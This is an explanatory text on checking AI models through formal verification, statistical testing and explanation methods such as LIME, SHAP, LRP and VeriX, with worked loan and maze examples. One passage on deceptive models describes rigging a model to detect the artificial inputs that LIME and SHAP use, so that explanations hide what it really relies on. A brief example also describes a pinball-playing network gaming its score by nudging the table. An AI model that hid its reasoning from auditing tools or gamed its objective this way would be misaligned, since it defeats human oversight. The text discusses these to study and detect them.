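The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 has well over a thousand times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but the winner proved all 18 of the VGG16 properties and only 61.5 per cent of the transformer ones. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, contain more complicated operations than sums and ReLUs. Some of the VGG16 properties allow only one pixel to change. The team that built the transformer problems had also removed those that a basic method could easily prove, so 61.5 per cent is the success rate on the harder ones.

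ACT, a tool that came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while no other tool reported more than 123. The result could be a breakthrough, but these problems can't confirm it because their makers had removed most cases with counterexamples. A tool that always answered "holds" would get a nearly perfect score, and the makers warn that the set may fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT also received ten penalties for wrong verdicts on other problems.

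Verifiers are programs and have bugs. Ladner and colleagues list the errors that verifiers made in a competition, counting wrong verdicts and missing or invalid counterexamples. One early-stage tool had 955 errors, and its maker mentions a last-minute bug. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and the winner had one. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its makers built it in two months with Claude Code.

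A counterexample is much easier to check than a proof, since anyone can run the network on the input and look at the result. Rounding can still change the verdict when an input lies very close to the limit, because verifiers often reason about exact numbers and computers round them. To accept a claim that a property holds, someone has to trust the verifier or obtain a proof that a separate program can check. The organizers hope to require such proofs eventually.

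Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. For one set of problems in the competition, researchers trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained to withstand changes of 2/255 labelled 84 per cent of the test photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that it kept the right label for 66 per cent. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures fell to 57 and 35 per cent.

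In a section headed "Verified Models Are Not Real Models", Dolcetti and colleagues contrast the competition's networks with language models that have hundreds of billions of parameters. They put the largest competition networks at a few million parameters. That figure is too low, since VGG16 has 138 million, but the language models are still more than a thousand times larger.

Language models also have too many possible inputs to check one by one, even with a faster verifier. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) considers a property that must hold for every text up to a certain length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10^47 texts of ten pieces. A verifier that can only run the model may have to try them all. To avoid this, someone has to describe the permitted inputs with a rule that lets the verifier reason about groups of texts. The rule might be a fixed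 sentence pattern with a few blanks, but chatbot users don't keep to such patterns.

### What a clean set of tests shows

Tests can't show that a model never fails, but they can support a claim about how often it does. Suppose the company takes 300 questions at random from all those its employees ask the leave assistant, and the assistant answers every one correctly. Let p be the share of all such questions that it gets wrong. If the 300 questions are independent, the chance of getting them all right is:

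(1 − p)^300

An assistant that gets 1 per cent of questions wrong would pass all 300 tests with probability 0.99^300, or about 0.049, and one with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to pass them all. Solving (1 − p)^300 = 0.05 for the failure rate p gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.00994. If the assistant passes every test, the company can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. The 95 per cent means that this method will set the limit too low at most one time in twenty.

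After n tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is close to 3/n. To show that an AI assistant's failure rate is below one in a thousand, a company would need about 3,000 clean tests, and for one in a million about 3 million. A single failure in 300 tests raises the limit from 1 to about 1.6 per cent. If the company then repaired the assistant, it would need a new sample of questions to test it, because it would have changed the assistant to pass the old ones.

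Random tests can support an upper limit on the failure rate, but they don't prove that a claim holds for all inputs. The claim that y is at most 0.19 fails on 0.25 per cent of inputs, so 300 random tests would all pass about 47 per cent of the time. The tester could then correctly report a failure rate below 1 per cent, even though the claim about all inputs is false. A low failure rate may be enough for a company's leave assistant, but probably not for a rule that the assistant must never disclose another employee's file.

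The calculation applies only to inputs that arise in the same way as the tests. Suppose the company opens the assistant to staff in another country, and one question in twenty now concerns local law that its documents don't cover. If the assistant gets all of those wrong, its failure rate is at least 5 per cent, which nobody could have learned from the original 300 tests. Goodfellow and Papernot describe the same restriction in statistical learning theory, which bounds a model's error on new examples, but usually only if they come from the same source as the training data. Attackers can choose inputs that don't meet that condition, and someone who finds one question that makes the assistant disclose a file can ask it as often as they like.

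A proof still holds when the inputs change, as long as the new ones satisfy its precondition. But both proofs and tests apply to one set of weights, so they have to be redone if the supplier retrains the model. Dolcetti and colleagues see the fact that an unchanging model needs only one proof as a reason to accept the large amount of resources it takes.

### Properties that nobody can write down

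The main objection to formal verification is that it can only check properties written as formulas, and nobody has a formula for the properties people care about most, such as whether a loan decision is fair or an answer is true.

Parts of fairness can be written as formulas, but the formulas can conflict. Dolcetti and colleagues distinguish group fairness, which requires similar results for different groups, from individual fairness, which requires similar results for similar people. Suppose the bank has 100 applicants from each of two towns and enough money for 100 loans. Sixty applicants from the first town and forty from the second score below the cut-off of 0.15. If the bank lends to those hundred people, it treats applicants with similar scores alike, but the towns have different approval rates. If it lends to fifty from each town, the rates are equal, but it refuses ten people from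 the first town who have better scores than ten it accepts from the second. A verifier could check either rule, but somebody has to choose the rule first, and the bank's customers may reject both.

"A true answer" is harder still, because a formula would have to connect a sentence with the state of the world. The company could translate its leave policy into logic, and some tools check a language model's answers against such rules. But an answer can follow from the rules and still be wrong if the rules are out of date. Dolcetti and colleagues say it is hard even to identify the properties worth verifying for models that generate text or images.

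Even properties that sound technical can be difficult to state. Goodfellow and Papernot argue that anyone who wants to verify an image classifier must first define all the inputs it should classify correctly. No one can write a formula that identifies every photograph of an albatross, so researchers instead verify the classifier's behavior under small changes to the pixel values of particular photographs.

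Narrow properties are still worth proving. For example, an aircraft's collision-avoidance system shouldn't advise a turn towards another aircraft, and engineers can state that kind of rule in terms of distance, angle and speed. If the bank's model breaks the rule about debt, a verifier can produce two applicants whose results show the violation, and the developers can look for the cause. In a smaller track of the 2026 competition, four tools found counterexamples to all 50 monotonicity properties for aircraft networks.

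This reply is convincing, but it leaves the broader properties unproven. The supplier's useless model, which gave every applicant a score of 0.10, could be proved to satisfy the debt rule. A supplier with such a proof can say that its model follows the rule, but a buyer should not conclude from this that the model's decisions are fair.

### Proofs about explanations

A verifier can also prove properties of an explanation. *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) presents a tool that finds a set of input features, such as pixels, that is enough to determine the model's answer. If those features stay the same, no change of up to ε in any of the others can alter the answer. Feature-attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME don't provide this guarantee.

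VeriX starts with an empty explanation and goes through the features one at a time. For each feature, it uses a verifier to check whether the answer would stay the same if that feature and all those already set aside could change. If the verifier proves that it would, VeriX sets the feature aside as irrelevant. If not, VeriX adds the feature to the explanation, and the verifier's counterexample shows a change that would have led to a different answer.

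In the two-input network, suppose a program reports "match" when y is at most 0.15 and "mismatch" otherwise. Both inputs are 0.5, so y is 0 and the program reports "match". Each input may change by up to 0.1. If only x1 changes, y is at most 0.1 and the answer stays the same, so VeriX leaves x1 out of the explanation. If x2 may change as well, y can reach 0.2 and the answer can become "mismatch", so VeriX includes x2. Fixing x2 at 0.5 therefore guarantees a match for any allowed value of x1.

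If VeriX had started with x2, it would have shown that fixing x1 guarantees a match. Both explanations are provably correct, and neither contains an unnecessary feature. A reader who sees only one of them might wrongly conclude that the other input doesn't matter. Wu and colleagues found that the order of the features greatly affects the size of the explanation, so VeriX starts with the features the model is least sensitive to.

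A sound verifier guarantees that the features in the explanation are enough, and one that is also complete guarantees that none of them is superfluous. With an incomplete verifier, VeriX has to keep every feature for which the verifier returns "unknown", so explanations get longer. For 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, explanations averaged 181 pixels with a complete verifier and 331 with an incomplete one.

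VeriX's proofs take time, an average of 175 seconds for each digit and 854 seconds for each traffic-sign image. LIME took less than 10 seconds for either. Anchors, a method that looks for parts of an image that are almost enough to determine the answer, took 13 seconds for digits and 26 for traffic signs. When Wu and colleagues laid 1,000 other images over the parts that Anchors had left out, only 37 of 100 digit explanations and 15 of 100 traffic-sign explanations held up every time. They did not run this test on VeriX. Its guarantee covers every possible change, but only up to 5 per cent of the brightness range for digits and 0.5 per cent for traffic signs, and pasting in another image can change a pixel by much more.

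Wu and colleagues also tried VeriX on a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera on its wing. The explanations included the painted lines, as expected, but also a patch of bare ground at the bottom of the image. They think the network depends on the absence of a line there. An engineer who saw only the painted lines highlighted would have missed the role of the bare ground.

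Later work has tried to reduce the computation required. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) shows that VeriX's running time climbs steeply as inputs get larger, because VeriX queries the verifier once for each feature. The paper's own method makes a single query, but it slows down more than VeriX as networks gain layers. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) explains simplified versions of a network first and refines them where necessary, which lets it handle much larger networks than earlier methods could. It still relies on verifiers that can't handle state-of-the-art models.

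*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) gives the most concrete figure for large networks. Its improved algorithm still takes around an hour per image to produce an explanation on networks with tens of millions of parameters. The developers had trained those networks to be easy to verify, and the experiments covered only ReLU networks. At that rate, a business that makes 1,000 decisions a day would need more than forty computers running around the clock to explain them all.

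Another approach is to choose a model that is easier to explain. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) covers models that add up the outputs of many small networks, each of which takes one feature as input. The number of verifier queries then grows with the logarithm of the number of features, so 1,000 features need roughly ten queries instead of 1,000, and each query involves only a small network. A bank could use such a model for loans, but the method doesn't help a company whose assistant runs on a language model.

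Provable explanations of language models are still at the demonstration stage. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies an explanation of how a model the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, closes a quotation. The proof covers a stated set of prompts and a limited choice of next words, and the researchers found a counterexample outside that set. The proof also applies to a component that they built and added to the model. The model's original mechanism for closing quotations is still in place and has not been verified.

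## Explaining a single decision by the weight of its inputs

Provable explanations such as VeriX's take too long to compute for most uses, so developers who want to know why a model made a decision often use faster methods that don't provide proofs, such as LIME and SHAP. These *feature attribution* methods give each part of the input a share of the credit for the output.

The argument that such explanations can help to verify a model has four steps:

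1. A model can give right answers for a bad reason.
2. Its test scores may not show this.
3. An explanation reveals the reason.
4. A person who sees a bad reason can recognize it.

Samek and Müller (2019) make a similar argument in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, and call models that make correct predictions from the wrong cues "Clever Hans" predictors. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900. He gave the right answer about 90 per cent of the time by reading the questioner's reactions.

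### Good scores for bad reasons

The best-known modern case also involves horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two image classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, a statistical summary of an image's details. Both scored very well on the test photographs, including those of horses.

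The researchers then applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards from a model's output, dividing it up at each stage of the calculation until every pixel has a share. The neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a small tag naming their source. When the researchers cut the tag out, the classifier's evidence for "horse" weakened considerably. When they pasted it onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". According to Samek and Müller, the tags were copyright marks that the organizers and entrants of the PASCAL VOC competition had overlooked for years.

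The test scores couldn't reveal the problem because the test photographs had the same tags as the training photographs. *Current cancer driver variant predictors learn to recognize driver genes* describes a similar fault in programs meant to identify the mutations that drive cancer. It distinguishes this fault from ordinary overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. A misleading pattern in both the training and test data improves the test score too.

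Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, measured how far a test score can mislead. They trained a classifier to tell internet discussion group posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It labelled 94.0 per cent of the test posts correctly, partly by relying on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. A second version, trained after the researchers had removed many such clues, scored 88.6 per cent. On a new collection of 819 web pages for each subject, the first version got 57.3 per cent right and the second 69.0 per cent, so choosing by test score would have meant picking the worse model.

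The pneumonia model described earlier is the other standard example, but the original account supports a narrower conclusion than later retellings suggest. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) traces the example to a mid-1990s project that compared several kinds of model. Neural networks were the most accurate. The rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk appeared in a different model, made of readable rules. The team reasoned that the networks must have learned the same pattern from the same data, but nobody used an explanation method to check.

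The team knew how to fix the asthma problem, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns the networks had learned. They chose logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, instead. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a person could find that weight and change it. The case is good evidence that a model can score well for a bad reason and that readable models help people notice this, but it doesn't show that LIME, SHAP or LRP would have found the asthma pattern in the networks.

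Caruana (2022) notes in a set of slides, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, that a model earns high test accuracy by learning the pattern, so test scores did not penalize it either. He adds that the unrepaired model would be good for health insurers but not for deciding on treatment.

Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a neural network that played computer pinball better than human players. Its heatmaps showed that it ignored the flippers. It nudged the table to keep the ball rolling back and forth over a high-scoring switch. A real pinball machine would soon register a tilt and stop this, but it was a good strategy for someone who wanted a high score in that program. A heatmap can draw attention to such behaviour, but a person still has to judge whether it suits the model's purpose.

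### How LIME works

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, in the same paper. It can explain any model that someone can run, because it never looks at the weights. It works in five steps:

1. It describes the input as a list of parts that people understand, such as the words of a message or patches of a photograph.
2. It makes many altered copies of the input by removing parts at random.
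3. It runs the model on each copy and records the output.
4. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
5. It fits a simple formula to the recorded outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few parts.

The weights in that sum are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the formula g that minimizes

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the model, π measures how close each copy is to the original, L measures how badly g matches f on the copies, and Ω measures how complicated g is. A longer formula g might match f better but be harder to read.

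Suppose a second bank uses a model that returns a refusal score between 0 and 1, and the bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.60. An applicant with a low income and several late payments scores 0.80. To see how each feature affected the score, a program hides one or both of them, fills in the hidden values from other applicants, and averages the resulting scores.

| Features left visible | Average refusal score |
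|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 |
| Income | 0.50 |
| Late payments | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.80 |

With two features there are only four copies. If LIME gives all four equal weight, the best formula starts at 0.25 and adds 0.30 for income and 0.20 for late payments. For this applicant the formula gives 0.75 instead of 0.80, because a low income and late payments together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects, and a plain sum can't include that extra increase.

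The answer also depends on how LIME defines "close". If each hidden feature halves a copy's weight, the same four scores give 0.33 for income and 0.23 for late payments. Nothing about the applicant or the bank's model determines which definition is right. With more features, LIME can try only a sample of the possible copies, so chance also affects the result. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

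Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that the method does not work for some models. If a classifier labels brown-tinted photographs "retro", for example, no set of patches can explain the label, because the tint covers the whole image. They also noted that LIME can measure how well its formula matches the model on the altered copies, so a user who sees a poor match knows not to rely on the explanation.

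### The refused loan in Shapley values

SHAP divides up the score using a rule from game theory for sharing a group's winnings among its members. The method, described in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), starts from a *base value*, the average output when nothing about the applicant is visible, which is 0.30 in the example. It then reveals her features one at a time and credits each with the change it causes.

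The credit depends on the order. If income comes first, it raises the score from 0.30 to 0.50, and late payments then raise it to 0.80. If late payments come first, they raise it only to 0.40, and income accounts for the rest. SHAP averages over all the orders:

| Order | Credit to income | Credit to late payments |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Late payments first | 0.40 | 0.10 |
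| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Income therefore receives 0.30 and late payments 0.20. Together they make up the full rise of 0.50 from the base value to her score.

For any number of features, the share of feature i is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features. Here n is the number of features, |S| is the size of S, and v(S) is the average score when only the features in S are visible. The first bracket is the proportion of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is the change in v when feature i joins S.

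Lundberg and Lee showed that, among explanations that add up separate contributions, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The contributions must add up to the model's actual output. A feature that is missing from the input must have a contribution of zero. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its contribution must not fall. LIME's formula for the loan broke the first condition when it gave 0.75. Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP, uses the same kind of formula as LIME but chooses the weights so that the result is the Shapley values. For this applicant it gives exactly 0.30 and 0.20.

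The full calculation quickly becomes impossible as the number of features grows. The pneumonia data has 46 features, which gives 2^46, or about 70 trillion, sets of visible features for each patient. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the exact problem is NP-hard, so software normally approximates the answer by sampling or by taking advantage of a particular type of model. The calculation is easy for linear models. If a model adds 0.02 to the score for each late payment and the average applicant has one, an applicant with five gets a contribution of 0.02 × (5 − 1), or 0.08, provided the features are independent.

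### What a hidden feature means

The Shapley rule guarantees a unique answer only after someone has chosen how to fill in the hidden features. Suppose a model looks only at income and returns 0.60 for a low income and 0.20 for a high one. Half of all applicants have low incomes, but three-quarters do in one neighbourhood. A low-income applicant from that neighbourhood scores 0.60, compared with a base value of 0.40.

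Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by averaging the model's score over people who share the visible features. If only the neighbourhood is visible, the average score is 0.50, since low incomes are more common there. The neighbourhood adds 0.10 when it comes first and nothing when it comes after income, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.05. Income's Shapley value is 0.15.

Lundberg and Lee also let a program treat the features as independent, which makes the calculation easier. The program then fills in the missing income from all applicants, wherever they live. The average stays at 0.40 when only the neighbourhood is visible, so the neighbourhood gets 0 and income gets 0.20.

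Both calculations satisfy the three conditions, but the first measures how much the neighbourhood would help someone guess the score, while the second measures whether the model uses the neighbourhood. The bank needs to know the latter if its rules forbid using it. A critic who saw the figure of 0.05 could wrongly accuse the bank of breaking its rule. A drawback of the second calculation is that mixing the features of different people produces applicants who could hardly exist, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years in the same job.

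Neither calculation shows whether the refusal was right. The contributions of 0.30 and 0.20 add up to the refused applicant's score even if that score is wrong. If a clerk had copied the late payments from another customer's file, SHAP would still credit them with 0.20. SHAP also can't show whether the applicant would have repaid the loan, or whether 0.60 is a sensible cut-off. If the bank sends her the list of contributions, she may notice that the late payments aren't hers, but only because she knows her own payment history.

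### Counterfactual explanations

SHAP calculated income's share of 0.30 by comparing the applicant's actual income with a hidden one. It never tried any particular higher income, so the share doesn't measure how much a higher income would have lowered her score. A *counterfactual explanation* gives a change to the input that would have led to a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells him that he would have got it with £45,000.

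To produce a counterfactual explanation for the refused applicant, a program needs a list of the features it may change and a way to measure the size of each change. It then searches for the smallest change that brings her score down to 0.60 or below. It might find that, with everything else the same, she would have been accepted with £9,000 more income or with no more than one late payment.

Whether a change in income is smaller than a change in late payments depends on how many pounds of income count as much as one late payment, and Wachter and colleagues leave that choice open. They suggest that several counterfactuals will often serve people better than the single closest one. Some changes are more useful than others, because an applicant can pay off a debt but can't change their age.

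Counterfactual explanations are meant to help people understand a decision, contest it and find out what to change next time, without the bank having to reveal how its model works. A counterfactual describes how the decision depends on facts about the applicant and leaves out what happens inside the model. Like a verifier's counterexample, it is easy to check by running the model.

However, the statement is true only of the model. Wachter and colleagues point out that a belief can depend on an irrelevant fact, as when someone trusts a person for being a Capricorn. If a model worked like that, "you would have been accepted if you had been born in January" would be a correct counterfactual, and it would show a reviewer at once that something was wrong. But a program reports only the changes it finds, and if it reported the £9,000 change instead, the reviewer would not learn that the model also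 used birth dates.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Using an explanation to verify a model's output depends on the explanation showing the model's real reason. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation describes the process that produced the output. An explanation can be clear and convincing without being faithful.

*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) describes the difficulty as a trade-off. A complete account of a neural network would list every operation it carried out, which nobody could follow, while the explanations people find easiest often don't let them predict what the model will do next. Gilpin and colleagues warn that researchers who judge explanations by asking people which they prefer may end up with ones that persuade without informing. They also consider simplifying an explanation to win trust unethical if users can't understand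 its limits.

Researchers can measure faithfulness directly when they already know how a model works. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple models that used at most ten words to judge whether a product review was positive, so the words that mattered were known in advance. On average, LIME found more than 90 per cent of them. This is good evidence that LIME is faithful to those models, but people mainly need explanations for models that nobody can read, where there is no list of true reasons to check against.

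For such models, researchers can remove the parts that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes. Samek and colleagues did this with an image classifier and 5,040 photographs, replacing small patches with random pixels in order of importance. The classifier's score fell faster with LRP's ranking than with that of *sensitivity analysis*, which ranks pixels by how much a slight change in each would alter the output. Deleting words from 4,154 text documents gave the same result. Samek helped to develop LRP, so independent comparisons would be more persuasive. Random patches also make a photograph unlike anything the classifier was trained on, which may lower the score for reasons unrelated to the original decision.

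Their picture of a rooster partly covered by yellow flowers shows why the rankings differ. Sensitivity analysis highlights the flowers, because changing those pixels to show more of the rooster would raise the score. LRP highlights the comb and wattle. Sensitivity analysis can correctly identify what would change the score and still mislead a viewer who takes the highlighted pixels for the reason the model answered "rooster".

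### Sanity checks on heatmaps

Some explanations fail a much easier test. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heatmaps depend at all on what a model has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and produced the heatmaps again. They did this for all the weights at once, for one layer after another in a cascade, and for a single layer alone. If a heatmap stays much the same after the model has lost what it learned, it can't help anyone find faults in what the model learned.

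The map should change when the model's weights change. In a simple model with output w1·x1 + w2·x2, the output's sensitivity to x1 is w1 and its sensitivity to x2 is w2, so new weights must give a new explanation.

In a second check, researchers shuffle the images' labels, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "bus". They train one model on the correct labels and another on the shuffled ones, then compare the heatmaps. Since the second model has learned no real connection between pictures and labels, its maps should look different. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps by the rank order of the pixels, by visual structure, and by the pattern of edges, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024).

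Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced heatmaps that were largely independent of both the model's weights and its training data, even though the methods had performed well on other measures. A program that traces the outlines in a photograph would have the same flaw. Given a photograph of a horse, it would draw a recognizable horse whichever model it was meant to explain, and a viewer might well take the drawing as proof that the model had based its decision on the horse.

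*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the results depend on the images. Its experiments used pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one model trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. A correct heatmap should therefore highlight the object that determines the answer. Guided Backpropagation and ordinary backpropagation both passed this version of the check, so it gave no reason to prefer one over the other. The reply weakens the case against Guided Backpropagation, but it doesn't show that the method is faithful on ordinary photographs, where, according to the paper, nobody knows what the correct heatmap would be.

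Researchers still use the checks. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapted them to models that locate several objects in one image. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to HiT, an image classifier designed to show how much each patch of an image contributes. The heatmaps changed a great deal when the researchers randomized the weights, and the paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model uses. The test can't support that conclusion. It can rule out a heatmap that doesn't change as useless, but a change shows only that the heatmap depends on the weights in some way, so a program that used the weights to scramble the picture would also pass.

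### Deceptive models and conflicting explanations

Faithfulness is harder to establish when the model's owner has something to hide. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) warns that malicious developers may be able to produce almost any explanation they like, even with established methods, citing Slack and colleagues (2020) and Zhou and Joachims (2023).

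A dishonest bank could manipulate the explanations that LIME and SHAP produce, because both methods run the model mostly on artificial applicants, some of them implausible, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years in the same job. The bank could add a program that detects these applicants, so that the model scores them by income but scores real people by neighbourhood. LIME and SHAP would then attribute the decisions to income. An outside reviewer would do better to compare the scores of real applicants who have similar finances but live in different places. With access to the code, the reviewer could also look for the added program.

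Explanations can conflict even when nobody is trying to mislead. Fresz and colleagues describe the "disagreement problem", a term from a 2022 paper by Krishna and colleagues. Different methods can explain the same decision differently, and there may be no way to tell which explanation is true. Some of these conflicts disappear once people know what each method measures. The two SHAP calculations disagreed about the neighbourhood, but both were correct because they measured different things. The conflict between LIME's two explanations for the refused applicant is harder to resolve, because the only difference in how they were produced was how quickly the weight of a copy fell as features were hidden.

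A reviewer with conflicting explanations can treat each as a hypothesis and test it on the model. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this in the horse case. The heatmap suggested that the tag mattered, and they got much stronger evidence by cutting the tag out and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari.

### Repairs

Inspecting heatmaps one by one can also miss problems. Lapuschkin and colleagues had looked at the neural network's heatmaps for all 20 classes of object without noticing anything wrong with the aeroplanes. They then used a program called SpRAy to group heatmaps with similar patterns. One group showed that the network recognized some aeroplanes by the borders of the image. The developers had padded the edges of images to make them square, and for aeroplanes the padding was usually plain blue sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's answers. SpRAy also found that the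 Fisher vector classifier recognized horses in four ways, by the horse and rider, by hurdles and other riding equipment, by the tag in upright photographs, and by the tag in wide photographs. A person still has to decide whether each strategy is acceptable, but can examine a few groups instead of thousands of heatmaps.

Caruana and colleagues avoid the problem by using models that people can read. Their pneumonia model has a graph for each feature, and for a few pairs of features, showing the effect on risk. The model adds up the values from these graphs to calculate the score, so the explanation matches the model exactly. A doctor can remove the asthma pattern by setting the asthma graph to zero or redrawing it. The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, probably because those patients also got faster or more intensive care. The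 original project had missed both of these patterns, although some of its models were readable too.

The readable model was at least as accurate as random forests, a widely used method that is hard to read. On 4,352 test patients its AUC was 0.857, against 0.846 for random forests. AUC, the usual measure, is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Readability is more doubtful on a larger problem. The same method's model for predicting which patients would soon return to hospital has 4,456 graphs and pairs of graphs, and the paper shows only the six that mattered most for each of three patients. The method also needs features with a clear meaning, such as age or blood pressure, rather than single pixels.

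Other researchers are working on better explanations of complex networks, including the provable ones discussed earlier. Fraunhofer HHI's *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains*, a look back at ten years of LRP, describes SemanticLens, a newer tool that aims to show what each neuron in a network does. The institute, which helped develop the tool, compares this to an aircraft maker's records of every part. The article reports no test of whether people find more faults when they use it.

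### Software and certification

Researchers have published code for most of these methods. The main difference for a user is whether the software explains an existing model or trains a new one.

| Software | What it produces | Models it works with |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | A short list of words, image patches or other features, with weights | Any classifier, or any model that predicts a number |
| SHAP, general version (Kernel SHAP) | A contribution for each feature, adding up to the difference from the base value | Any model, but slowly |
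| SHAP, special versions | The same | Linear SHAP for linear models, Tree SHAP for models built from decision trees, Deep SHAP for neural networks |
| LRP toolbox | A heatmap or a score for each input | Neural networks |
| MLTK | A graph for each feature and for some pairs of features | Only the readable models that it trains itself |

*Coalitional strategies for efficient individual prediction explanation* (2021) calls SHAP one of the most used methods, especially in biology and medicine, but also very time-consuming. The papers describing these programs date from 2015 to 2021, so a team should check that a program still gets updates before relying on it.

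Between January and March 2024, Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts from Germany, Austria and Switzerland about how useful such tools are in practice. The experts knew about both explainable AI and certification. Several had used explanations successfully to find errors in a model, to check during development that it was behaving plausibly, or to understand their data better. They often chose SHAP because it was free and easy to use, although they knew of the criticisms and doubted its reliability. They also complained that some methods gave different results each time.

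The experts expected much less from explanations in certification, where an independent body confirms that a product meets a standard. Some thought explanations would make little difference, because certifiers can set performance thresholds and because explanations of complex systems are not robust or complete enough. Others wanted to include them, since certification is meant to prevent harmful defects and explanations had helped them find some. Even they saw explanations as one small piece of evidence alongside tests and formal verification. The researchers recruited the experts through their own contacts, so the study is better evidence of which objections exist than of how common they are.

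Two of the experts noted that certifiers currently check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the requirements of a standard, but assume that the evidence is correct. A manufacturer may wrongly believe that the heatmaps it submits show why the model made its decisions, and certifiers have no procedure for detecting the error.

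## Whether an explanation lets a person check an output

Even an accurate account of how a model produced an output may not show whether the output is right, which is usually what someone who has to act on it wants to know. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps with a single decision only to the extent that it lets the person check whether the output is correct, which they call "verification". For example, a loan officer can't tell from SHAP's breakdown of an applicant's score whether the refusal was right.

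The theory covers one situation, in which an AI recommends an answer, perhaps with an explanation, and a person makes the final decision.

### Better together than apart

Several studies have found that people decide better with an AI's advice and explanations than they do alone. This is weak evidence that the explanations help if the AI is more accurate than the people. Suppose a person gets 70 of 100 questions right and the AI gets 90. The person would score 90 by copying all of the AI's answers without reading the explanations.

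The stricter standard of *complementary performance* requires the person and the AI together to do better than either does alone. In this example they would have to get more than 90 right, so the person would have to reject some of the AI's ten wrong answers without rejecting too many of its right ones. The main obstacle is *over-reliance*, or accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. People can also under-rely on an AI by rejecting output that is right. In a question-answering study, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people missed 3.9 per cent of their opportunities to benefit from the AI and were misled on 1.7 per cent.

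Fok and Weld object to judging a person's reliance on AI advice by whether the advice turned out to be right. If two identical loan applications get the same advice and only one borrower repays, following the advice counts as right in one case and as over-reliance in the other. They would rather ask whether the person relied on whichever was more likely to be right, their own judgment or the AI's, given what was known at the time. Judging reliance by the outcome is still common in experiments.

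### Mazes, birthplaces and film reviews

Fok and Weld's clearest example is a maze. An AI is asked whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit, and it answers yes and marks one. Finding a path could mean exploring dozens of dead ends, but checking the marked one only means following it and looking for walls. Similarly, for many hard problems in computer science, finding a solution can take a computer extremely long, while checking a proposed one is quick. A person with such an AI can accept the marked paths that work and focus on the mazes where the marked path fails.

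A failed check doesn't show that the answer is wrong. A path that crosses no walls proves that the maze can be solved, but if the path goes through a wall, another path may still exist. Similarly, if the passage cited by the leave assistant doesn't mention sixteen weeks, the employee knows that the citation is bad, but the figure may still be correct and appear in a different document.

A small change to the question can make the same explanation useless. Suppose the maze has three exits and the AI has to name the nearest. A path to the exit it recommends doesn't show that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld predict that marking only this path would not produce complementary performance, while marking the shortest path to each exit would. They did not test either prediction. The second seems optimistic, since the person would still have to trust that each marked path was the shortest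 to its exit.

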